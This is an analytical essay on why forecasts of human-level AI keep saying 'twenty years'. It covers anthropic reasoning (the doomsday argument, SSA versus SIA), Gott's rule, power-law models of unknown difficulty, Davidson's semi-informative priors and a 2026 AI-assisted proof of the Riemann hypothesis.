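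In the philosopher John Leslie's shooting room thought experiment, two ways of counting also give different answers. The organisers of a game put one person in a room and roll two dice. If they roll a double six, they shoot everyone in the room and the game ends. Otherwise, the people inside leave unharmed and a group ten times as large enters. No matter when the game ends, the last group makes up about 90% of everyone who entered, so about 90% are shot, even though each group had only a 1 in 36 chance of being shot.

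In AI research, the arrival of human-level AI corresponds to the double six, and each year's researchers correspond to the group in the room. Suppose the field doubles every ten years and AI, if it hasn't already arrived, has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year. Before anyone knows the arrival date, researchers always have a 50% chance of seeing human-level AI within twenty years. But if we count researcher-years after AI has arrived, about 75% of them fall within twenty years of its arrival, provided the field lasted long enough.

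The two numbers would agree on average over many such fields if the fields' growth rate were below the hazard rate. Here growth is 6.9% a year and the hazard rate is only 3.4%, so the rare fields that last a long time grow so large that they dominate any total, and nearly all of their researchers are close to the end.

The paradox disappears if the game has a maximum size. If the organisers run out of people, the last and largest group will sometimes survive. Such games are rare, but they have so many survivors that, over many games, 1 in 36 of the people who enter are shot. Research fields also have a maximum size. Turchin notes that there are only about 25 million programmers in the world.

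Someone in the room who knows that the dice are fair should put their chance of being shot at 1 in 36, however many of the people who ever enter will die. Likewise, a researcher with good evidence about the hazard rate should use it. For a researcher who does not know the odds, the answer depends on whether one accepts the self-sampling assumption or the self-indication assumption, two rival rules of anthropic reasoning.

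### From distance to belief

All of these calculations concern how far researchers actually are from arrival. To explain why so many researchers say arrival is about twenty years away, the position argument also needs a premise about what they believe.

If researchers judged their distance from the goal correctly, early forecasts would have had long horizons and later ones short horizons. Simon and Good would have had to name dates more than sixty years away, but they named dates about twenty years away. The field's growth can't explain their short forecasts either, because they worked when the field was tiny and, as it turned out, far from its goal.

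Alternatively, researchers might reason from their position, as Turchin did. This would produce a constant horizon, since the formula gives a median of one doubling time whenever someone applies it. But at the growth rates measured for AI, their median forecast should stay between two and eight years. Someone could get to twenty years by giving a date by which AI was almost certain, because the 95% point for a five-year doubling time is 21.6 years, but that would not be a median forecast. The timing is also a problem, because Simon and Good made their forecasts before 1973, when Turchin says the physicist Brandon Carter proposed anthropic reasoning.

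A looser premise is that people in a growing field see new money, colleagues and results and infer that success is near. That is plausible, and it might make forecasts too early, but it doesn't explain why researchers would say twenty years in particular. Researchers could also estimate how much more work the problem needs and how soon a growing field will have done it. But they would need to judge how difficult the problem is, which they can't do from the size of the field.

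## Whether a researcher's position is evidence about the date

A researcher in 2026 knows the date, roughly how many people work on AI and how fast that number is growing. They may also have noticed that if the field grows until human-level AI arrives, most of its researchers will have worked shortly before then. Two people who know the same things about AI can disagree about whether this should change their forecast. Philosophers have argued over the same question since the 1980s, mostly as it applies to the survival of humanity.

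### The doomsday argument

According to the doomsday argument, humanity will probably die out sooner than other evidence suggests, because otherwise the people alive now would be unusually early in its history. Brandon Carter thought of it first, and the philosopher John Leslie first set it out clearly in print. Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, explains the logic with two urns, one containing ten balls and the other a million, numbered from 1 upwards. You pick an urn by tossing a coin and draw ball number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the ten-ball urn and one in a million from the million-ball urn, so the probability that you picked the ten-ball urn rises from 50% to 99.999%.

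In the doomsday argument, the number on the ball corresponds to a person's birth rank, their place in the order of all human births, which is around 60 billion for people alive now. Suppose there will be either 200 billion humans in total or 200 trillion. Before considering their birth rank, someone who has studied nuclear weapons, asteroids and other dangers gives the smaller total a 5% chance, which is their prior. If they are a random human, a birth rank of 60 billion is a thousand times more likely under the smaller total. Bayes' theorem weights each prior by how likely that total makes the evidence, which raises the 5% to 98%.

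The controversial step is "if they are a random human". Bostrom calls this the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, you reason as if you were drawn at random from all actual observers in your reference class, the group you compare yourself with. You don't have to believe that a random draw took place. On the minimal reading in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), you imagine that you don't yet know what your memories contain, only that they are one of the sets of memories that exist in the universe.

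### Gott's rule and six old dogs

Gott's rule, which Turchin applied to AI, is related to the doomsday argument but cruder. Using only something's present age, it gives a 95% chance that the thing will last for another 1/39 to 39 times that age. Counting from 1950, as Turchin did, AI research was 76 years old in 2026, so it would have between about 2 and 3,000 years left.

*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows why something's age alone isn't enough to predict how much longer it will last. If you know only that it is in progress, it is equally likely to be in the first or second half of its life. Once you learn its age, your estimate should start from your prior beliefs about how long such things last, exclude the durations it has outlived, and keep the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. For example, a very old dog doesn't have an even chance of doubling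 its age, even though about half the dogs in a random sample are in the first half of their lives.

In December 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs owned by people in his physics department. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of reaching that age, so he should have expected to come out $3,000 ahead. Gott replied, "I don't do bets." By mid-2008 all six dogs had died, and none had doubled its age.

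Gott also objected that his rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list. Caves agrees, but points out that Gott's published predictions concern particular things whose age he knew, such as the Berlin Wall.

The rule does give sensible answers when the prior probability of a total duration T falls off as 1/T². Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, found that among Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990, the number with running time T peaked at 50 to 100 days and then fell off roughly as 1/T^1.7. That is close enough to 1/T² to explain why Gott had done well with long-running shows.

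Caves therefore allows the rule when nobody can identify a relevant time scale. AI forecasters can identify several, including the growth of computing power and how quickly AI systems have been gaining abilities. If they use only the field's age, they leave out relevant evidence, like someone predicting how much longer an old dog will live without considering how long dogs usually live.

Bostrom had made much the same objection to Gott in 1997. He thinks Leslie's version of the doomsday argument avoids it, because that version starts from a prior based on everything else we know. A fair test of the position argument should start from the same kind of prior.

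### Adding the growth rate to the hazard rate

Suppose human-level AI will arrive R years from now, and take the reference class to be everyone who works in the field before then. Each further doubling of the field before arrival roughly doubles the total number of researchers, so it halves the chance that a randomly chosen one is working today. If the field grows at rate g, that chance is proportional to e^(−gR). The same factor describes how much time a random researcher has left, but here it multiplies a prior p(R):

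new probability of R ∝ p(R) · e^(−gR)

With a constant hazard rate λ, the prior is p(R) = λ·e^(−λR). Multiplying it by e^(−gR) gives a distribution proportional to e^(−(λ+g)R), which has a constant hazard rate of λ + g. Under SSA, the researcher should therefore add the field's growth rate, g, to the yearly chance of success, λ.

If the prior median is M years and the field doubles every D years, the new median is MD / (M + D) years. For example, a prior median of 50 years implies a hazard rate of 1.4% a year. If the field doubles every ten years, adding its growth rate of 6.9% a year raises the hazard rate to 8.3%, and the median falls to about 8 years.

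| Prior median | Field doubles every 5 years | Every 10 years | Every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 4.0 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| 50 years | 4.5 | 8.3 | 14.3 |
| 100 years | 4.8 | 9.1 | 16.7 |
| 1,000 years | 5.0 | 9.9 | 19.6 |

The new median is always shorter than the doubling time, and in a fast-growing field the prior hardly matters. With a ten-year doubling time, a fact about how many people work in the field is enough to bring an enthusiast who started at 20 years and a sceptic who started at 1,000 to within about three years of each other.

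### How SIA cancels the shift

The main rival to SSA is the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which you reason as if your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Olum explains the difference with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is heads?

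Under SSA, heads is 50% likely before you see your room number. A low number is certain if the coin landed heads and has a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails, so seeing one makes heads 99% likely. Under SIA, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Seeing a low number is 100 times as likely if the coin landed heads, so the probability of heads rises to 50%.

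The same thing happens in a research field. If arrival is later, the field will have had more researchers in total, by a factor proportional to e^(gR). SIA multiplies the prior by that factor before the researcher takes the date into account:

p(R) · e^(gR) · e^(−gR) = p(R)

The forecast therefore stays at 50 years. There is also a simpler argument for this. The same number of people work on AI in 2026 whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2080, so under SIA, being one of them favours neither date.

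### Which rule to use

The best argument for SSA is that most people who used it would be right. Bostrom (2002) points out in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that if everybody who ever lives guessed that they were not among the first tenth of all humans, 90% would be right. A Cro-Magnon man who used the argument would have been badly wrong about his species' future, but Bostrom doesn't count that against it, because any method based on probability misleads some people in unusual positions.

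However, this success rate counts people within a single history. Olum imagines God repeating the coin toss many times. Half of all the people in low-numbered rooms would be there after heads and half after tails, so if they all bet according to SSA's 99%, half would lose. Leslie accepts this but says that one shouldn't judge probabilities in such cases by imagining repeated bets. Having to reject that test seems a serious drawback of SSA.

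Olum also argues that if an experimenter fills the rooms with people picked at random from a large pool, being picked is evidence that the experimenter needed a lot of people, so the SIA answer is right. The SSA answer would be right if the experimenter had promised you in particular a place however the coin landed. But the experimenter can't have made that promise to all thousand people who exist after tails, because heads creates only ten.

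SSA can also require someone to bet against known odds. Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, imagines a device that will destroy the world only if a random number generator picks 47 from the numbers 1 to 50. If humanity would otherwise have a long and populous future, SSA implies that we should expect 47. Similarly, a research field could promise to hire a million people if its next experiment failed. With researchers as the reference class, its present members should then be confident that the experiment will succeed, because failure would make them unusually early. Nobody would accept such a promise as a way to get good results, but adding g to λ involves the same reasoning if λ is a real yearly chance. Leslie thinks the doomsday argument is much weaker when the future is not yet determined, though Bostrom disagrees.

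SIA also has an implausible consequence, which Bostrom calls the presumptuous philosopher. In his thought experiment, physicists have two equally good theories of the universe, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Before the physicists can run an experiment to decide between them, a philosopher who accepts SIA announces that the theory with more observers is about a trillion times more likely. SIA would also make it certain that the universe is infinite, as long as that had any prior probability above zero. Bostrom rejects SIA for these reasons.

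Olum replies that the philosopher may be right, or that theories should perhaps get lower priors the more observers they imply. Bostrom had also argued that the doomsday argument can't cancel SIA's preference for large universes here, because nobody in the example knows their birth rank. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, answers that the doomsday argument works without that knowledge. This dispute matters less for AI forecasts than it seems to, because SIA makes no bold prediction for a researcher who knows the date and the size of the field.

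Dieks (2005), in *Reasoning About the Future*, rejects the doomsday argument without assuming SIA. He argues that our ordinary probabilities already reflect our place in history. A researcher in 2026 who gives human-level AI a 50% chance within fifty years is making a judgement about the fifty years after 2026. A researcher who forgot the date would have to change the forecast drastically, and learning the date again would reverse the change. The SSA calculation starts with a forecast that already takes the date into account, and then adjusts it for the date again.

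This seems the best reason not to adjust the forecast, because it needs no theory about people who might have existed. Bostrom himself finds it unclear whether one can imagine having all the usual evidence about humanity's dangers without knowing one's birth rank, as justifying the SSA step would require. Imagining this is probably even harder in AI, because most of the evidence about how far away the goal is, such as what the latest systems can do, also reveals roughly what year it is and how much the field has grown.

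Philosophers have not settled the matter. Bostrom thinks the doomsday argument fails and also rejects SIA, but Adelstein argues that anyone who rejects SIA has to accept the doomsday argument. In *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, Turchin treated his estimates of different researchers' opinions as trades in a prediction market and got about even odds that some form of the argument is valid. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, from October 2026, still compares SSA and SIA with newer rivals.

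### What a twenty-year forecast cannot contain

If SSA were correct, the familiar twenty-year forecasts might already include the update. A median of twenty years corresponds to a constant hazard rate of 3.5% a year. If the forecaster reached that rate by adding the field's growth rate to an earlier hazard rate, the field can't have grown by more than 3.5% a year, which means doubling every twenty years. In a field that doubled every ten years, the earlier hazard rate would have to be minus 3.5%. Hazard rates can't be negative, so a twenty-year forecast in that field can't already include the update.

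So if a field doubles in less than twenty years, a researcher in it who believes the hazard rate is constant and gives a median of twenty years has not made the full SSA update. All the measured doubling times for AI research are well under twenty years.

The test also works for other priors, as long as they never make a later year more likely than an earlier one. It fails for people who think human-level AI is impossible for some time and then likely. Suppose a researcher is sure that it is at least 15 years away and gives it a 50% chance of arriving in the ten years after that, so their median is 25 years. If the field doubles every ten years, the full SSA update lowers that median by only five years, to 20, but this researcher already had a detailed view of how much work remained.

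A twenty-year forecast could also include part of the update. Assuming a ten-year doubling time again, someone who started at 50 years, gave SSA and SIA even odds and averaged the two resulting distributions would get a median of about 18 years. That is suspiciously close to the usual twenty, though it can't explain forecasts as old as Simon's and Good's.

### Who counts as being in the same position

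The result λ + g depends on treating oneself as a random AI researcher, and there are many ways to define that group. Starting from a median of 50 years, the doubling times for different groups give quite different answers:

| What one counts | Doubling time | New median |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications | 8.2 years | 7.0 years |
| People at the NeurIPS conference | 6.6 years | 5.8 years |
| Computer science authors on arXiv | about 4 years | 3.7 years |
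| Papers in arXiv's AI category | 1.8 years | 1.7 years |
| People who think about AI timing, by Turchin's estimate | 5 to 10 years | 4.5 to 8.3 years |

Bostrom shows that one can't simply choose the reference class to suit the question. Leslie thought one could, just as someone drawing coloured balls can decide how pink a ball must be to count as red. In Bostrom's example, the people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out at the same time as humanity. Someone who belongs to both groups gets two different probabilities for the same event, depending on which group they use. The table would contain the same contradiction if human-level AI put an end to both the publications and the conference.

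Bostrom's example of haemophilia is even closer to the AI case. New treatments might one day remove the condition from the human population. Bostrom thinks a woman with haemophilia has no special reason to expect this soon just because it would make her place among all the people who ever have the condition more typical, and he seems right. AI researchers who expect their field to finish soon because most of its members live near the end are making the inference he rejects.

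The update almost disappears if the reference class is all humans. If the field doubles every ten years, arrival in 30 years rather than 10 means about four times as many AI researchers in total, so someone who reasons as a random AI researcher favours the earlier date by four to one. For someone who reasons as a random human, the chance of being an AI researcher in 2026 depends on how many such researchers there are and how many humans there will ever be, neither of which has to change with the arrival date. Even if human-level AI killed everyone, 20 more years would add only about 2.6 billion births to the 110 billion or so that have already happened, which would favour the earlier date by only 1.02 to one.

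The position argument has a serious problem even if SSA is correct. Bostrom warns that SSA often gives wrong answers when one leaves out observers who belong in the reference class. He imagines knowing that the universe contains equal numbers of small and large civilisations. Most people live in the large ones, so you probably do too, and finding that you live early in your civilisation only cancels that inference, leaving the odds even. For an AI researcher, the people left out could be researchers in other fields. If the researcher knows how often fields stay small or grow large and bases the prior for AI on that, their own position in the field should not change it.

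Gwern (2025), in *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument*, makes fun of the freedom to choose a reference class. The forum LessWrong began in 2009, and by 2025 Gwern had found 44 earlier mentions of the doomsday argument there. By Gott's reasoning, one should expect 44 more, which would take until 2041 at the same rate, with a 95% range from late 2025 to 2649. Gwern presents this as a prediction that AI is a long way off and everyone can relax.

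Turchin had already made a similar calculation in earnest. He counted the years since 1993, when he thought a large group of people first knew the doomsday argument, and got 2043, close to Gwern's 2041. Gwern's parody works because it uses the method Turchin applied to AI research, which is to count what has happened so far and expect as much again. Mentions on LessWrong came at a steady rate, so the median wait is 16 years. If Gwern had counted papers in arXiv's fast-growing AI category, the median wait would have been less than two years.

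Turchin was aware of some of these problems. In *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*, he noted that he did no AI research himself and that the moment he looked at the field wasn't really random.

AI systems that do research make the class even harder to define. *Will an AGI ASI adopt the doomsday argument* points out that if the number of AI models keeps growing exponentially, an AI that considers its place among all observers might find that it is exceptionally early. If AI systems that do research count as researchers, the class continues after human-level AI arrives, and most of its members would probably come then, when machines could do nearly all the research. A human researcher in 2026 would be close to the beginning of that class, and the factor e^(−gR) would no longer apply, because it assumes that the class ends when human-level AI arrives.

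### Growth that ends without success

A field's growth can also end in failure, and the SSA update makes an early end more likely whether the field succeeds or fails. Hanson (1998) says in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument* that someone who has just taken up a new fashion shouldn't assume they are among the first, because the fashion is as likely to be on its way out as on its way in. Someone who joins a popular research field could be in the same situation.

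To include this possibility, let μ be the yearly chance that the field collapses for good before it succeeds. The SSA update raises the total hazard rate from λ + μ to λ + μ + g, but the chance that the field ends in success is still λ / (λ + μ), however fast it grows. If success and collapse each have a 1.4% chance per year and the field doubles every ten years, the field has a 50% chance of ending within about seven years. Half of those endings are successes, so the chance of human-level AI in that time is 25%.

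A temporary slump has a different effect. AI research recovered from the AI winter, and the researchers who joined later belong to the same class as those who worked before it. People who worked just before the slump may therefore have been near the end of a period of growth but far from the end of the field.

### The same answer for every young field

If two fields both double every five years, a researcher in either who starts with a constant hazard rate gets a median of less than five years under SSA, even if one field is a year from its goal and the other is trying to build something impossible. A commenter on Turchin's 2015 essay raised this problem using the example of the EmDrive, a proposed spacecraft engine that was supposed to work without propellant. Gott's rule, if it applied to inventions, seemed to give a 75% chance that somebody would solve the EmDrive's problems by 2057. Turchin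 replied that the method should work where people are clearly trying to create something physically possible. That restriction is sensible, but applying it requires some knowledge of the particular technology, and one might also be able to use that knowledge to estimate how long the work will take.

A similar complaint about the doomsday argument is that it makes an early end to humanity more likely whatever the other evidence is. *Suspicious arguments regarding cow counting* defends the argument by suggesting that our usual way of handling evidence may be biased, in which case the correction should always go in the same direction. Similarly, if scales read two kilos too heavy, we should subtract two kilos whatever is on them.

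This is a fair reply, but people can check scales with a known weight. The equivalent for research would be a record of fields that succeeded sooner than their researchers expected, especially the fast-growing ones. The early forecasts of human-level AI were wrong in the other direction. Good's 1970 forecast of about 1994 was far too early, and the SSA update would have moved it even earlier, to 1974, if one treats his 24 years as the median wait under a constant hazard rate and uses the five-year doubling time that Turchin's figures suggest for the period.

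## How not knowing the difficulty produces a constant forecast

If a field keeps growing and nobody knows, even roughly, how much work the problem needs, a forecaster can say "twenty years" every year. This can happen without any selection effect, and without the forecaster thinking about their own place in the field's history.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, treats such a problem as having a hidden threshold, which researchers' total effort must reach to solve it. People can sometimes estimate the threshold fairly well. Giving every child a laptop would be hard, for example, but one can work out the cost. But people don't know the threshold even to within a factor of ten for an economical fusion reactor, a proof of the Goldbach conjecture or a superintelligent machine.

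### A power law for unknown difficulty

Someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem has no reason to find a doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years more promising than one from a million to two million. Cotton-Barratt points out that this kind of ignorance leads to a power law. The chance that the problem needs more than E researcher-years is proportional to

E^(−α)

where α is a positive number that sets how fast the chance falls. Statisticians call this a Pareto distribution. If researchers have already put in E without success, the chance that they will still have failed when the total reaches E′ is (E/E′)^α, so only the ratio of the two totals matters.

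Now let total effort grow at the continuous rate g. After R more years it will have grown by a factor of e^(gR), and the chance that the problem is still unsolved is

e^(−αgR).

The hazard rate is a constant αg, so the median horizon is ln 2 / (αg), which equals the doubling time divided by α. This horizon is the same whenever one makes the forecast.

If a forecaster uses a power law for the problem's unknown difficulty, it makes sense to keep a constant horizon, even though this implies that another year of research brings the goal no closer. Each year of failure rules out easier versions of the problem, so the work that probably remains grows along with the work already done. A growing field can do this larger amount of work in the same time.

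The value of α matters a great deal:

| α | Chance of success in the next doubling of effort | In the next tenfold increase | Median horizon if effort doubles every 5 years | Every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 29% | 68% | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.25 | 16% | 44% | 20 years | 40 years |
| 0.15 | 10% | 29% | 33 years | 67 years |

A forecaster can therefore get twenty years from a five-year doubling time by taking α to be 0.25, but this requires some confidence about the problem's difficulty. Cotton-Barratt suggests calling a problem's difficulty unknown if no range from X to 10X has more than a 30% chance of containing it. That requires an α of about 0.15 or less, which gives a horizon of more than thirty years at the same doubling time. He says a stricter or looser limit than 30% could also be reasonable, so this doesn't rule out twenty years,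 but complete ignorance does lead to longer forecasts than the familiar twenty years.

If the model is right, forecast horizons should also change when the field's growth rate does. According to Turchin's figures, the doubling time of AI publications rose from about five years to 8.5 after 1995. With α at 0.25, the median horizon should therefore have risen from 20 years to 34. The recorded forecasts are too few and too scattered to show whether it did.

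### How a forecast moves while nothing happens

The constant forecast depends on measuring effort in work rather than calendar time. If the power law is applied to calendar time with α = 1, it becomes Gott's rule, and the median wait equals the field's age. Counting from 1956, a forecaster using this rule would predict a wait of 4 years in 1960, 44 years in 2000 and 70 years in 2026. The wait lengthens because each new year adds a smaller share to the total.

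In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) used a Pareto distribution for a different event, the moment when researchers can see how much work remains. They compare this to an aircraft starting to taxi to the runway, not to its takeoff. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *New Paper*, they conclude that people should put much more emphasis on short-term strategies than they would under a less skewed distribution with the same median. If time is measured in calendar years, the yearly chance of the event under such a distribution is highest now and falls with each year that the event doesn't happen.

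Cotton-Barratt also considers someone who can name a lowest and a highest plausible difficulty and gives every doubling between them the same chance. If researchers have put in z units of work without success, and the upper limit is y, the chance of success from one more unit is

1 / (z · (ln y − ln z)).

The corresponding figure for the power law is α/z. The two formulas are similar while the limit is far away, but the chance under the upper limit rises as researchers approach it. With that limit, the median in a steadily growing field is half the time left until effort reaches the limit. Four forecasters who all say "twenty years" today would therefore give different forecasts later, even if the field kept growing and nothing else happened.

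| What the forecaster believes | Horizon now | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remaining work is known | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Every doubling up to a known limit is equally likely | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| A power law in effort | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A power law in calendar time, with α = 1 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Real forecasters know more than any of these four. Cotton-Barratt notes that a Pareto distribution always leaves some chance of success in the next minute, although people can often see that a problem won't be solved that soon. The distribution also implies that the problem has a solution, which may be false.

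### Davidson's trials

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy made the most detailed forecast of human-level AI from this kind of ignorance. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much people were putting into AI research and that they had not yet built AGI. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

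He started from Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if you know only that it has risen on each of the last N days, and answered (N + 1) / (N + 2). For AI, each year is a trial, and 64 trials had failed by the end of 2020. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of success in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

However, the same rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%, although nothing about AI has changed. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter version of the work, Davidson objects that the rule ignores what we already know, in this case that ambitious research projects rarely succeed right away. Caves made a similar objection to Gott's rule.

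Davidson therefore replaced Laplace's assumptions with four inputs that one can choose. The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds, and he settled on about 1/300 for a year of research. The number of virtual successes sets how slowly failures change one's mind. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

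1 / (N + n/v).

If someone starts with an estimate of 1/100 per trial and then sees a hundred failures, the estimate drops to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson preferred one virtual success, or perhaps a half. The other two inputs are the date from which failures count, usually 1956, and the definition of a trial.

He chose 1/300 by comparing AI with several groups of other achievements. Scientists took a median of 75 years to achieve eleven ambitious technologies and discoveries, but that list leaves out failures, so he used 1/300 as a cautious estimate. Inventions that transform work and society have been so rare that he thought the figure should be below 1/130. He estimated from past data that a notable unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. He called all these arguments "fairly weak" and thought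 anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 was reasonable.

With one virtual success and years as trials, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson then treated each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial instead. He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, would get the same forecast as before. He estimated that AI research was growing at 11% a year, which meant about two and a half times as many trials each year as in a field growing at 4.3%. This raised the chance of AGI by 2036 to 8%.

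In his third version, a trial was a 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system so far. This gave 15%, because computation was growing fastest. Davidson gave each version an initial weight of 30%, left 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and reduced the weight of any version that made AGI likely by 2020. His central results were 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%.

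Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the method with diagrams, and gives a 10% chance of AGI by about 2044 and a median date after 2100. It mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which is Davidson's probability of AGI by 2036 when trials are years. A first-trial probability of 4% would have meant even odds of AGI within the first 24 years of research.

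### What decades of failure should teach

Davidson's researcher-year version is closely related to the power law. If every 1% increase in effort has the same known chance of success, the result is exactly a power law with a fixed α. Davidson treats the chance as unknown, so each failure lowers his estimate of it. His central inputs correspond to an α that falls from about 0.08 in 1956 to 0.05 by the end of 2020.

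The constant forecast has a weakness, because a forecaster who keeps saying "twenty years" has to hold α fixed however many doublings of effort fail. Suppose someone gave a median of twenty years in 1956, the field grew steadily, and they revised their estimate with one virtual success, as Davidson did. By the end of 2020 their median would have been 84 years. With ten virtual successes it would have been about 25, close enough to twenty to look constant in the records.

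Davidson thinks a value of ten makes forecasts change too slowly, unless the forecaster has good reason to be sure how hard the problem is, such as having seen many similar problems. So not knowing the difficulty can make a constant forecast reasonable, but only for people who are confident about how success depends on effort. It better explains why different people give similar forecasts. A researcher who joined in 1990 would give the same horizon as one who joined in 1960 if both started from the same α and neither counted the years before they joined as failures.

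### What the method leaves out

Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about how close current AI systems are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of the time were clearly far from the goal. In 2026 the exclusion makes them too low. Repeating his researcher-year calculation for the end of 2026, with the same growth rate, gives about a 5% chance of AGI in the next ten years. When he wrote, the calculation gave 8% by 2036. It doesn't count what AI systems have learned to do since then, so the estimate fell only because six more years passed without AGI.

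Davidson meant the result as a starting point for people to adjust. Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, gave much higher probabilities in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Karnofsky was forecasting "transformative AI", which is not quite the same as AGI, but most of the difference in their figures probably comes from his using evidence that Davidson left out.

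Another problem is that the first-trial probability, the most important input, depends on the choice of comparisons. Reviewers suggested adding ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold, which would lower it. Two people who choose different comparisons can therefore use the same formula and disagree by a factor of ten.

Another possible objection is that building AGI could require several steps, so that early trials would have almost no chance of success and later ones would have more. Davidson tested a model of this kind. Its chance per trial started much lower than in his own model but came within a factor of two after a few decades, because someone isolated from news of the research can't tell how many steps remain. This is a good defence of his model for a forecaster who knows nothing about progress, but not for one who can see which steps researchers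 have already completed.

### The Riemann hypothesis on two clocks

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and so how prime numbers are distributed. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala took its age as a hint that a proof was not close. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI system Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, after several independent programs had checked the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

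In 2012 the problem was 153 years old. By Gott's rule, the chance of a solution within the next 14 years was 14 / (153 + 14), or about 8%. A week before the proof, the chance of a solution within the following year was only 0.6% by the same rule.

Counting effort can change the answer a lot. If mathematical research grew by 4.3% a year, total effort rose by a factor of 1.8 in those 14 years. With α = 1, the chance of a solution was 1 − 1/1.8, or about 45%.

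But α = 1 is hard to defend here. If effort had grown at the same rate since 1859, it would have risen about 600-fold by 2012, and a problem with α = 1 would have had only a 1 in 600 chance of remaining unsolved. Davidson's figure for mathematical conjectures, 1 in 170 per year, is more realistic. At 4.3% growth it implies an α of 0.14, which makes the chance of a solution in the 14 years 8% again. Effort would have had to grow about 140-fold to give a 50% chance.

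Human mathematicians did nowhere near that much extra work, but an AI system might have. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that versions in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician writing a hundred pages of proof a year would need 2,500 years to produce that many.

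Length is a poor measure of effort, though. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo's attempt at a proof without AI is 940 pages long, or about nine years of writing at the same rate. It is unfinished and has known problems, but if a repaired version were about as long, most of the 250,000 pages would reflect how the machine writes rather than how much work the problem needed. Nobody yet knows whether AI multiplied the effort on the Riemann hypothesis by two or by two hundred.

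People who followed the field also had evidence that neither clock uses. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the known minimum share of the function's zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the main problem was no closer to being solved. By October AI had proved a weaker relative of the hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

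Most forecasters still expected to wait for a proof. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Williams notes that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that forecasts still pointed to 2035 a week before the proof. That date was nine years too late, but much closer than Gott's rule, which gave a median wait of 167 years. One solved problem can't refute an 8% forecast, since 8% events do happen, but it does show how much accuracy a forecaster can lose by looking only at a problem's age.

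### When machines do the research

Once AI does research, the number of human researchers no longer measures how much research is done. With a power law, the chance of success in a given year depends on the percentage that year's work adds to the total so far. If human researchers add 10% a year and α is 0.25, the yearly chance is 2.4%. If AI systems also do as much work as the humans, the year adds 20% and the chance rises to 4.5%. If they do nine times as much, the total doubles within the year and the chance is 16%. Someone who counted only the humans' work would estimate that the total grew by 10% in all three cases.

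A single jump in AI labour would raise the chance only temporarily. In the last example, if humans and machines did the same amount of work again the next year, that work would increase the new total by only half, and the chance would fall to about 10%. The chance stays high only if AI labour keeps growing fast. In that case, the doubling time of AI labour replaces the field's, and a forecaster with a fixed α should shorten the horizon accordingly.

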